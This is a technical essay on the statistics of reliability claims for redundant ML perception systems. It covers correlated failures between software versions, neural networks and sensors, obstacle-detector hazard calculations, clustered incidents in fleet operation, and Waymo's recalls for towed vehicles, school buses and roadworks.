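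### Why separately built versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs written by separate teams should not be expected to have the independent failures software engineers once hoped for, even if the teams never communicate. The argument uses the difficulty θ(x) of an input x, the probability that a newly written version fails on it.

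1. The teams work separately, so two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over the operational profile, θ is p, the failure probability of an average version.
3. The average of θ² is p² plus the variance of θ. This is the probability that both versions fail.

The result exceeds p² unless every input is equally difficult. Setting it equal to the two-channel formula gives ρ = variance of θ ÷ [p(1 − p)], the same kind of ratio as the intraclass correlation for scenes.

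Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modelling of Coincident Failures in Multi-Version Software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the joint failure probability is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the difficulties. That covariance can be negative, so diverse channels can do better than independent ones. An invented example with three channels shows both results:

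| Kind of encounter | Share | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Dark clothing at night | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.004 |
| Glossy surface | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| **All** | **1** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |

Channels A and B miss the same encounter with probability 0.0036, which is 36 times the product of their average miss rates. For A and C, the probability is 0.000064, about a third less than the product. All three channels have the same average miss rate, so testing each one separately cannot show which pair to install.

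The same effect appears in control software that runs continuously. In simulations of two-channel software whose failure rates varied over the input space, the mean time to system failure changed by more than a factor of ten within a plausible range of parameters. It was shorter when both channels had high failure rates in the same regions than when their weak regions differed.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million random inputs.

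Even the worst version failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, about 126 such inputs would be expected.

Redundancy still helped. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The correlation between two versions' failures averaged only about 0.02, but that was much larger than the versions' failure probabilities, so it was enough to make the vote dozens of times worse.

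### Correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether independent channels could make it feasible to prove that automated cars are safer than human drivers. They first estimated how much data a direct test would need. German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres. They required an automated car to be 10 to 100 times safer, allotted a tenth to a half of the acceptable risk to perception, and assumed one labelled frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. Depending on these choices and the confidence level, a test without a fatal failure would need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling even 1.5 trillion frames would have cost about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

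With two independent channels, the requirement falls to between 52 million and 99 billion frames. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises the lower figure to 36.9 billion, about 700 times as many.

The saving also depends on what counts as a joint failure. The calculation treats each kilometre as one trial, so two channels that fail 900 metres apart can count as failing jointly. If each trial were 10 metres, the 52 million frames would fall to 5.2 million. Anyone who multiplies two probabilities in a safety case therefore has to define the trial and explain why failures in different trials cannot combine to cause harm.

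Gottschalk and colleagues then found that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes essentially as much data as the direct test. The example with two 1 per cent channels shows why. To support the claim that one channel misses at most 1 per cent of the encounters that the other missed, testers need about 300 such encounters, and the first channel must detect them all. Collecting 300 misses at a rate of 1 per cent takes 30,000 encounters, the same number that the direct test needs.

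Their experiments used small networks that classified handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or tiny colour photographs (CIFAR10). They trained the networks in pairs, and the two networks in a pair could have the same or different training pictures, architectures and starting weights.

| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same training pictures | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Error correlation, separate training pictures | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
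| Error rate with separate training pictures | 10% | 34% |

Only separate training pictures made much difference. Pairs that also differed in architecture and starting weights still had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65.

The networks' errors coincided most on the pictures they were most certain about. The correlation was 1.0 in the one-eighth of letters with the lowest combined uncertainty and 0.25 to 0.45 in the one-eighth with the highest. Some of the confident errors may be due to wrong labels, which cause every good network's answer to be counted as a mistake. If they are real errors, a monitor that checks for disagreement or uncertainty would not detect them.

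Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer on letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. A designer can therefore get a low correlation by accepting worse channels, but this defeats the purpose of redundancy.

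Using different views of an object helped more. Five networks each classified a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3 per cent of digits. Multiplying their separate error rates gives 0.09 per cent, so assuming independence still underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of about 30.

These networks were far weaker than a current road or rail detector, so 0.6 is not an estimate for one. But the experiments show that neither different architectures nor separate training is enough to make errors independent.

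### Camera, radar and lidar

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to err independently than two networks that process the same image. Darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a radar. However, published correlations between the misses of cameras, radars and lidars on the same encounters are hard to find. Berk (2018) listed the dependence between errors of different sensor technologies as future work, and more recent publications mostly discuss the causes of this dependence without measuring it.

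*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes independent sensor failures as a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also shift the position of objects while each sensor appears healthy.

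According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can often prevent shared hardware and software faults by technical measures. Using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common factors behind insufficient performance, but not eliminate them. For example, a pedestrian about to step out from behind a lorry is hidden from camera, radar and lidar alike.

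A fault tree treats its basic events as independent, so it can't easily represent such factors. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) models two redundant sensors with a network of conditional probabilities, in which one condition can influence several others. Its example shows how to represent the dependence but not how strong it is, because the data do not come from an actual perception system.

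Some designs duplicate the whole chain from sensor to driving decision. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a BMW design with three driving channels and proposes switching between channels when one performs badly. This relies on the hypothesis that some channels sometimes have a problem while others do not. This is plausible, but calculating the probability of failure requires knowing how often all the channels have a problem at once.

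Developers could look for correlated errors in recordings from existing fleets, which contain many hours of overlapping camera, radar and lidar data. But someone has to establish independently what was there, because comparing the sensors only with each other won't reveal an object that all of them missed.

### The freight-train detector

The obstacle detector of Gleirscher and colleagues shows how much a hazard rate can depend on multiplication. Its target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with two encounters in 24 hours. Each detection module has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three modules feed a voter that brakes the train unless all three report a clear track.

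With a miss probability of 0.04 per channel, the published calculation has three steps:

1. One module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
3. At 2 ÷ 24 encounters per hour, the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 290 times below the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues also give the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The correct product is 2 ÷ 24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice as high. The mistake does not affect the system result, and the corrected rate is still below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ that they later state for each module.

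The independence assumption matters far more. A train hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it, so the calculation amounts to raising 0.04 to the sixth power. To allow for dependence, we can use the beta-binomial model, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as an alternative to the binomial for redundant sensors. With encounters in place of clusters, it is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a beta distribution of difficulty (which has nothing to do with the beta factor). If every pair of channels has the same correlation ρ, the probability that all six miss is

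Π (a + i) ÷ (a + b + i), with the product taken over i = 0 to 5,

where a = 0.04 × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ and b = 0.96 × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ.

| Correlation ρ | One module misses | All three modules miss | Hazard rate per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.0035 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 |
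| 0.1 | 0.0054 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 780 |

The detector meets its target at a correlation of 0.01 but not at 0.05. At 0.25, the value for the five views of a digit, its failure rate is 780 times the target. Even 0.01 is safe only under this model. If one obstacle in 830,000 is invisible to all six channels, those misses alone bring the failure rate up to the target, but their effect on the correlation is far too small to measure.

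Dependence between modules also raises the hazard rate more than dependence inside them. If the correlation between the two channels of each module is 0.1 but the modules are independent, the hazard rate is 2 ÷ 24 × 0.0054³ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. If instead the channels in each module are independent but 1 per cent of each module's misses come from a cause shared by all three modules, the rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the target.

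Gleirscher and colleagues require evidence that the channels in a module are independent. They run both channels on the same pictures and use a published algorithm to find the pixels that were essential for each channel's answer. They then compare the two sets of pixels with a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two variables are related. If the test shows a dependence, the developers retrain the neural network or change its structure.

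Passing this test does not show that the channels' misses are independent. Two channels can rely on different parts of a trailer, such as its wheels and its outline, and both miss it when the whole trailer is in shadow. Conversely, two good channels will often rely on the same pixels because that is where the obstacle is. Comparing the misses themselves would be more relevant.

A chi-squared test may find no dependence because there was too little data. In 1,000 encounters, two channels that each miss 4 per cent should share about 1.6 misses if their misses are independent, and about 3.5 if the correlation is 0.05. The test can hardly distinguish these numbers, so the correlated pair has roughly an even chance of passing. The safety case therefore needs an upper limit on the correlation rather than a non-significant test result.

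Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras at once. They expect at least one channel to detect this, for example because successive pictures are identical and show no shapes, and to stop the train. The channels' misses then have to be independent only in the remaining conditions. This is sensible for dense fog, but a thin haze may hide a distant obstacle without making the picture look faulty, so a test should include conditions just below the threshold at which the cameras report a problem.

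The railway standard EN 50129 is stricter than the calculation because it allows redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, and a neural network's misses are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore conclude that the existing European railway standards alone cannot support certification. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows developers to account for failures from imperfect machine learning.

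### Redundancy arguments for road vehicles

ISO 21448 allows developers to set separate test targets for redundant channels if one working channel is enough to keep the function safe. They must either check that the channels share no failure modes or include the dependence in the statistical model. Betschinske and colleagues think this could save a lot of testing, but note that the analysis requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure. They add that a fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually neither economically feasible nor desirable.

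Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made an influential version of the argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). To keep dangerous sensing mistakes to at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, they proposed three subsystems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two subsystems do, so it misses a danger if two subsystems miss it at the same time.

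Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that two subsystems fail together with probability at most c × p², where p is each subsystem's probability of error and c is a constant. This is weaker than assuming complete independence. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability of a missed danger is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to phantom dangers, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². If c is about 1, each subsystem needs a p of about 10⁻⁵, and they conclude that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data can replace 10⁹.

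The conclusion depends on c staying small as the subsystems improve. The two-channel formula gives c ≈ 1 + ρ ÷ p. At p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 770, and the limit on mistakes rises from 10⁻⁹ to almost 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Making a subsystem ten times better in easy conditions, but no better in conditions where the others also fail, increases c.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their condition with physical reasoning. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors because of metal objects, which rarely affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, but the researchers expect different errors, with cameras missing objects and lidars reporting phantom ones. This makes a low correlation credible for some causes, but they provide no measurement of c, and a limit near 10⁻⁹ requires a measurement that covers all causes together.

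Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, applies a similar argument to two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each could drive the car alone and would have a dangerous sensing failure once in 10⁴ hours on average. Weast multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours between joint failures, ten times his goal of 10⁷. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure for humans, one injury accident in 50,000 hours, gives a ratio of 2,000.

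Multiplying two hourly rates also gives a result per hour squared. To obtain an hourly rate, we need to know how long each failure lasts. If both channels fail λ times an hour, independently and for τ hours each time, one channel fails during a failure of the other at a rate of

2 × λ² × τ per hour.

With λ = 10⁻⁴, Weast's 10⁸ hours is correct if each failure lasts half an hour. If failures last a second, they coincide once in 180 billion hours. If they last a day, as when mud stays on a lens and the car keeps driving, they coincide about once in 2 million hours, which misses the goal.

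Shared causes set a minimum rate of joint failure that does not depend on the duration. If each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours and 1 per cent of its failures also affect the other channel, joint failures happen at least once in a million hours. Meeting the goal of 10⁷ hours between joint failures requires a share of at most one in 1,000. To demonstrate that share with 95 per cent confidence, developers would have to see about 3,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared. This would take 30 million hours of driving, the same as a direct test of the whole system.

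## Writing the claim and checking it in operation

The safety case needs a result, stated in a sentence or two, that somebody else can check. "99.9% accuracy per frame" is inadequate because it doesn't show how often the system misses an object. If only one frame in a thousand shows a sign, a program that never reports a sign is still 99.9% accurate.

A better claim for the runway-sign detector, with invented test results, would be:

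> Version 4.2 of the detector, which confirms a sign after 6 detections in 12 frames, misses at most 2 in 10,000 No Entry signs, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit applies to permanent signs free of snow, by day and by night, at taxi speeds of up to 30 knots. During a year of normal taxiing, the detector encountered 30,000 such signs and missed none. The developers assume that after the detector misses one sign, the probability that it misses the next is at most one half.

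A reviewer can recalculate the claim with a different repeat-failure probability. At 0.5, the Klotz model requires 3 ÷ (0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁴) = 30,000 signs without a miss. If the reviewer considers 0.5 too optimistic and uses 0.9, the same test supports only 1 miss in 1,000 signs.

The claim leaves out flight hours so that an airline whose airplanes meet more than 0.5 signs per flight hour can recalculate the hourly rate without repeating the test.

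### What would overturn the claim

Before the system enters service, the developers should write down which observation would make them give up each assumption. After that, it is too easy to explain away an awkward observation.

| Assumption | Observation that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 2 in 10,000 signs | Ten or more separate runs of missed signs in 50,000 encounters |
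| After a missed sign, the chance of missing the next is at most 0.5 | Eight missed signs in a row |
| Airplanes meet 0.5 signs per flight hour | Taxi records with a clearly higher average |
| The test had the same mix of conditions as real use | A much larger share of night taxiing than in the test |
| Crews use the aid only in the stated conditions | Flights on which the aid was active while snow covered the signs |
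| The test labels include every sign | A sign on an airport chart that is missing from the labels |
| The detector works on board as it did in the test | A different output when the onboard computer processes a recorded test frame |

The thresholds in the first two rows come from the claim. A detector exactly at the limit starts a run of misses about once in 10,000 signs. It therefore averages five runs in 50,000 signs, and has a 3 per cent chance of ten or more. Each run has at most a 0.5⁷ = 0.8 per cent chance of reaching eight signs, so the chance that at least one of five runs does so is at most about 4 per cent.

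The last row matters because developers often train a neural network on one kind of computer and run it on another. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this transfer.

A claim can also be a prediction. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability of future operation without failure that is compatible with an assessor's beliefs. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent sure that a detector misses at most one sign in 100,000. In the worst case, the detector is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong. The chance that it meets the next 10,000 signs without a miss is therefore at least 0.95 × exp(−0.1) = 86 per cent, and an airline can check whether it does.

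### Counting failures in service

A missed sign leaves no entry in the detector's log, so operators need another way to notice misses, such as comparing the log with an airport chart. Any such method will overlook some, but operators can roughly estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 20 incidents, someone else's cameras find 15, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The company found 10 of the cameras' 15 incidents, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30. This estimate also assumes that the two methods find incidents independently. If both tend to overlook the same inconspicuous incidents, the true total is higher.

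All copies of a classifier share its failure region. If an unusual road layout misleads one vehicle in a fleet, it will probably mislead the others that pass before somebody changes the layout or stops the fleet. A fleet's incidents therefore tend to come in groups that share a cause.

Suppose a fleet has 12 incidents in 10 million hours, or 1.2 per million hours. The interval for this rate depends on how many of the incidents were independent:

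| | 12 independent incidents | 2 causes with 6 incidents each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 12 | 2 |
| Exact 95% interval for the expected number of events | 6.2 to 21.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| Incidents per event | 1 | 6 |
| Incidents per million hours | 0.6 to 2.1 | 0.15 to 4.3 |

With two causes, the upper limit is about 30 times the lower one, compared with about 3.4 times for independent incidents. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each cause produces six incidents, while the next cause might produce one or twenty.

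If the groups differ in size, a rough number of independent events is

(Σ g)² ÷ Σ g²,

where g is the number of incidents in each group. Two groups of six give 144 ÷ 72 = 2. A group of eleven and a single incident give 144 ÷ 122 = 1.2, so this record is worth little more than one event.

Incidents with the same cause can still be independent. If a faulty program mishandles a certain kind of sign, and 12 vehicles meet 12 such signs in unrelated places, each encounter is a separate trial. These incidents count as 12 in a claim about that version's failure rate in the same operation, but as one in a claim about how often new versions introduce this kind of fault. For each incident, an investigator should therefore record the encounter, any situation it shared with other incidents, and the software fault.

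### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless car run by the US taxi company Waymo struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo described them in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

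The pickup was at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. Waymo wrote that its software may predict the motion of such a vehicle incorrectly, so the fault lay in prediction. Nothing in the account suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup, so a better classifier would probably not have prevented either collision.

The two cars collided with the same truck because they ran the same software, so for most purposes the two collisions count as one event. If collisions were independent and each car had one such collision in a million hours, a fleet of 444 cars, the number in the recall, would have one about every 2,250 hours. The chance of another within ten minutes of the first would then be about 1 in 13,500.

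Waymo updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024. Its later recalls for school buses, roadworks and flooded roads concern other causes.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

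The cars already had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The software had detected the need to stop, so the fault was in prediction and planning. Waymo fixed the planning so that waiting for the bus now takes priority over clearing its path.

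Waymo finished the update on all 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025. The company believed the cars then handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. A week after the update was complete, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents the district had documented.

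At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause. Because a person made the classification error, the incident would count in a claim about how often the car illegally passes school buses, but not in one about how often the classifier misses them.

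In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 update was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the filing, points out that the inquiry is not a finding that the repair failed and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

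"Most incidents came after the update" is weak evidence about the rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after it may span up to a year, so there could be more incidents after the update even if the rate fell considerably.

To compare failure rates before and after the update, an investigator needs the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met in each period. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the cars were covering about two million miles a week in 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or nearly one per million miles at that pace, but most of those miles had no stopped school bus nearby. Citations also undercount the failures. Waymo received none for the first known incident, which its own monitoring found.

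### Thirteen incidents on three days

Waymo's trouble with motorway roadworks is closer to a classification failure. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into planned roadworks, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed those seven incidents to the cars failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

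If each day's incidents shared a cause, the 13 incidents count as (1 + 5 + 7)² ÷ (1² + 5² + 7²) = 169 ÷ 75, or about 2.3 independent events. An analyst who entered 13 in the formula for independent incidents would get an interval that is much too narrow.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and returned to them in late June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed section of road near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) adds that Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the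 cars' performance.

### Evidence after a software change

A new version of a classifier is a different function with a different failure region, so evidence about the old version supports a claim about the new one only if somebody can show a connection between the two.

Recorded encounters keep most of their value when the classifier changes, because developers can run the new version on them. The same is true of hours in service only if the operator stored the sensor data. Recordings become weaker evidence if developers repeatedly use the same ones to choose between versions. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test designed for 95 per cent confidence. If developers test 20 such versions and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

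Developers can reuse evidence for an unchanged classifier only if its inputs also stay the same. A new camera, lens or image compression would change those inputs. The school-bus recall shows the danger of keeping evidence for part of the software just because nobody changed that part. The rule about blocking priority vehicles had been in the software before August 2025, but Waymo wrote that the dangerous behaviour appeared only with the new predictions.

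Assessors can count hours on the old version by using conservative Bayesian inference, which relies only on beliefs they can defend. Salako and Zhao cite studies that apply it when a new system appears to improve on the one it replaces. Their companion paper describes a related approach for when a system is replaced or moved to a new environment, in which the evidence only has to suggest that the system is "no worse" than before.

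A simplified calculation shows how such an argument works:

1. From the old version's record, an assessor is 95 per cent sure that it misses at most 1 encounter in 100,000.
2. From a comparison of the two versions, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse.
3. In the worst case, the two doubts never coincide, so they add up to 15 per cent. The assessor can therefore be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version also misses at most 1 in 100,000.

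If the target is 1 miss in 10,000, the remaining 15 per cent lies just above it in the worst case. The new version must then pass about 13,400 independent encounters before the assessor can be 95 per cent sure it meets the target. Without the old evidence, it would have to pass 30,000, by the rule of three.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence in 10⁻⁵ before new tests | New encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
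|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 2,100 |
| 90% | 85% | 13,400 |
| 50% | 45% | 34,900 |

With only 50 per cent confidence, the argument is no better than the rule of three. It also works only if the old version was clearly better than the target. If the old record supported only 1 miss in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence would stay at 85 per cent no matter how many encounters the new version passed, because a system just below the target and one just above it are almost equally likely to pass.

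The first row is attractive, but 99 per cent is hard to justify. An assessor who relied only on the release history would need 98 releases in a row that were no worse than their predecessors, under the formula (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for n successes. Higher average accuracy is not enough either, because retraining may improve the detector on common objects but make it worse on a rare, dangerous one.

### What a repair leaves behind

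Repairing the cause of an incident removes that cause's contribution to the failure rate, at best. Whether much remains depends on how the incidents were spread over causes. The Good–Turing estimate for kinds of object that a test never contained also works for causes of failure. After perfect repairs of every cause that has appeared, the expected remaining rate is approximately

number of causes seen exactly once ÷ hours of operation.

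Suppose that the 12 incidents in 10 million hours had 12 different causes. After the developers repair all 12, the expected rate is still 12 ÷ 10 million, or 1.2 per million hours. So many different causes suggest that there are many rare ones and that the repairs removed only a few of them. If the incidents instead had two causes with six incidents each, the estimated rate after the repairs would be zero, but as with kinds of object, this estimate is not an upper limit.

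Clustering therefore makes the present failure rate harder to estimate but repairs more valuable. A reviewer can estimate the rate fairly well from twelve scattered incidents but poorly from two groups of six. When the incidents are scattered, though, there is little hope that repairs will lower the rate.

Waymo's recalls illustrate that repairing one fault is little evidence about others. The update for school buses did not help with closed ramps. A further recall, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged, concerns cars that may slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo first tightened weather restrictions and updated its map data while it worked on the software.

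### Whether to state a number at all

Some engineers would drop failure probabilities for software and rely on rigorous development instead. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute that statistical methods meant for random hardware failures suit software. They write that many practising engineers are suspicious of this use, although academic papers had not challenged it. The IEC 61508 standard accepts such statistics, but the aviation software standard DO-178C does not.

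Writing to a mailing list in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor objects that readers without specialist knowledge, including some in government, take the numbers in a standard at face value. He believes this has held back the British nuclear industry. He would remove the subject from the standard and let developers propose another way to show that their software is acceptably safe.

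Clustering strengthens this objection, because a figure that wrongly assumes independence still looks more scientific than an honest description of how the team worked.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions of the model they criticise. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure, so an example without these properties does not refute the model. Littlewood and Strigini also defended probabilistic evaluation in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. But in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, a message to the same mailing list, Ladkin (2022) conceded that many of the published techniques have prerequisites that are hard to assure in practice.

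For a classifier, randomly drawn encounters can come close to a Bernoulli process, but a reviewer can investigate how close only if the safety case states that it assumes one.

Relying on rigour also requires such assumptions, because the team must believe that a rigorous process produces a sufficiently reliable classifier. The team does not have to state how reliable, on which mix of encounters or with how much dependence between misses. For neural networks, a rigorous process also includes measurements. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped development process, in which developers manage the training data, train the network, evaluate it on separate test data and verify it again on the onboard hardware. The evaluation covers performance guarantees and known failures, which then go into the safety assessment. A team that follows this process already has a number and has to decide whether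 to publish it with its assumptions.

If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the developers should state in the safety case the limit that their evidence supports, perhaps 10⁻⁴ per encounter, without claiming that tests have demonstrated the target. They should describe separately what they expect redundancy and rigorous development to add. Regulators can then decide whether to restrict the system's use or ask for more evidence.

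In 2025, Waymo believed its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, but it did not state a rate, unit or confidence level for that comparison. Suppose it had instead claimed that cars with the November software illegally pass at most one stopped bus in 1,000, including cases in which a remote assistant decides. Austin's schools could have checked that claim with stop-arm cameras, like those on the bus the car passed in January.
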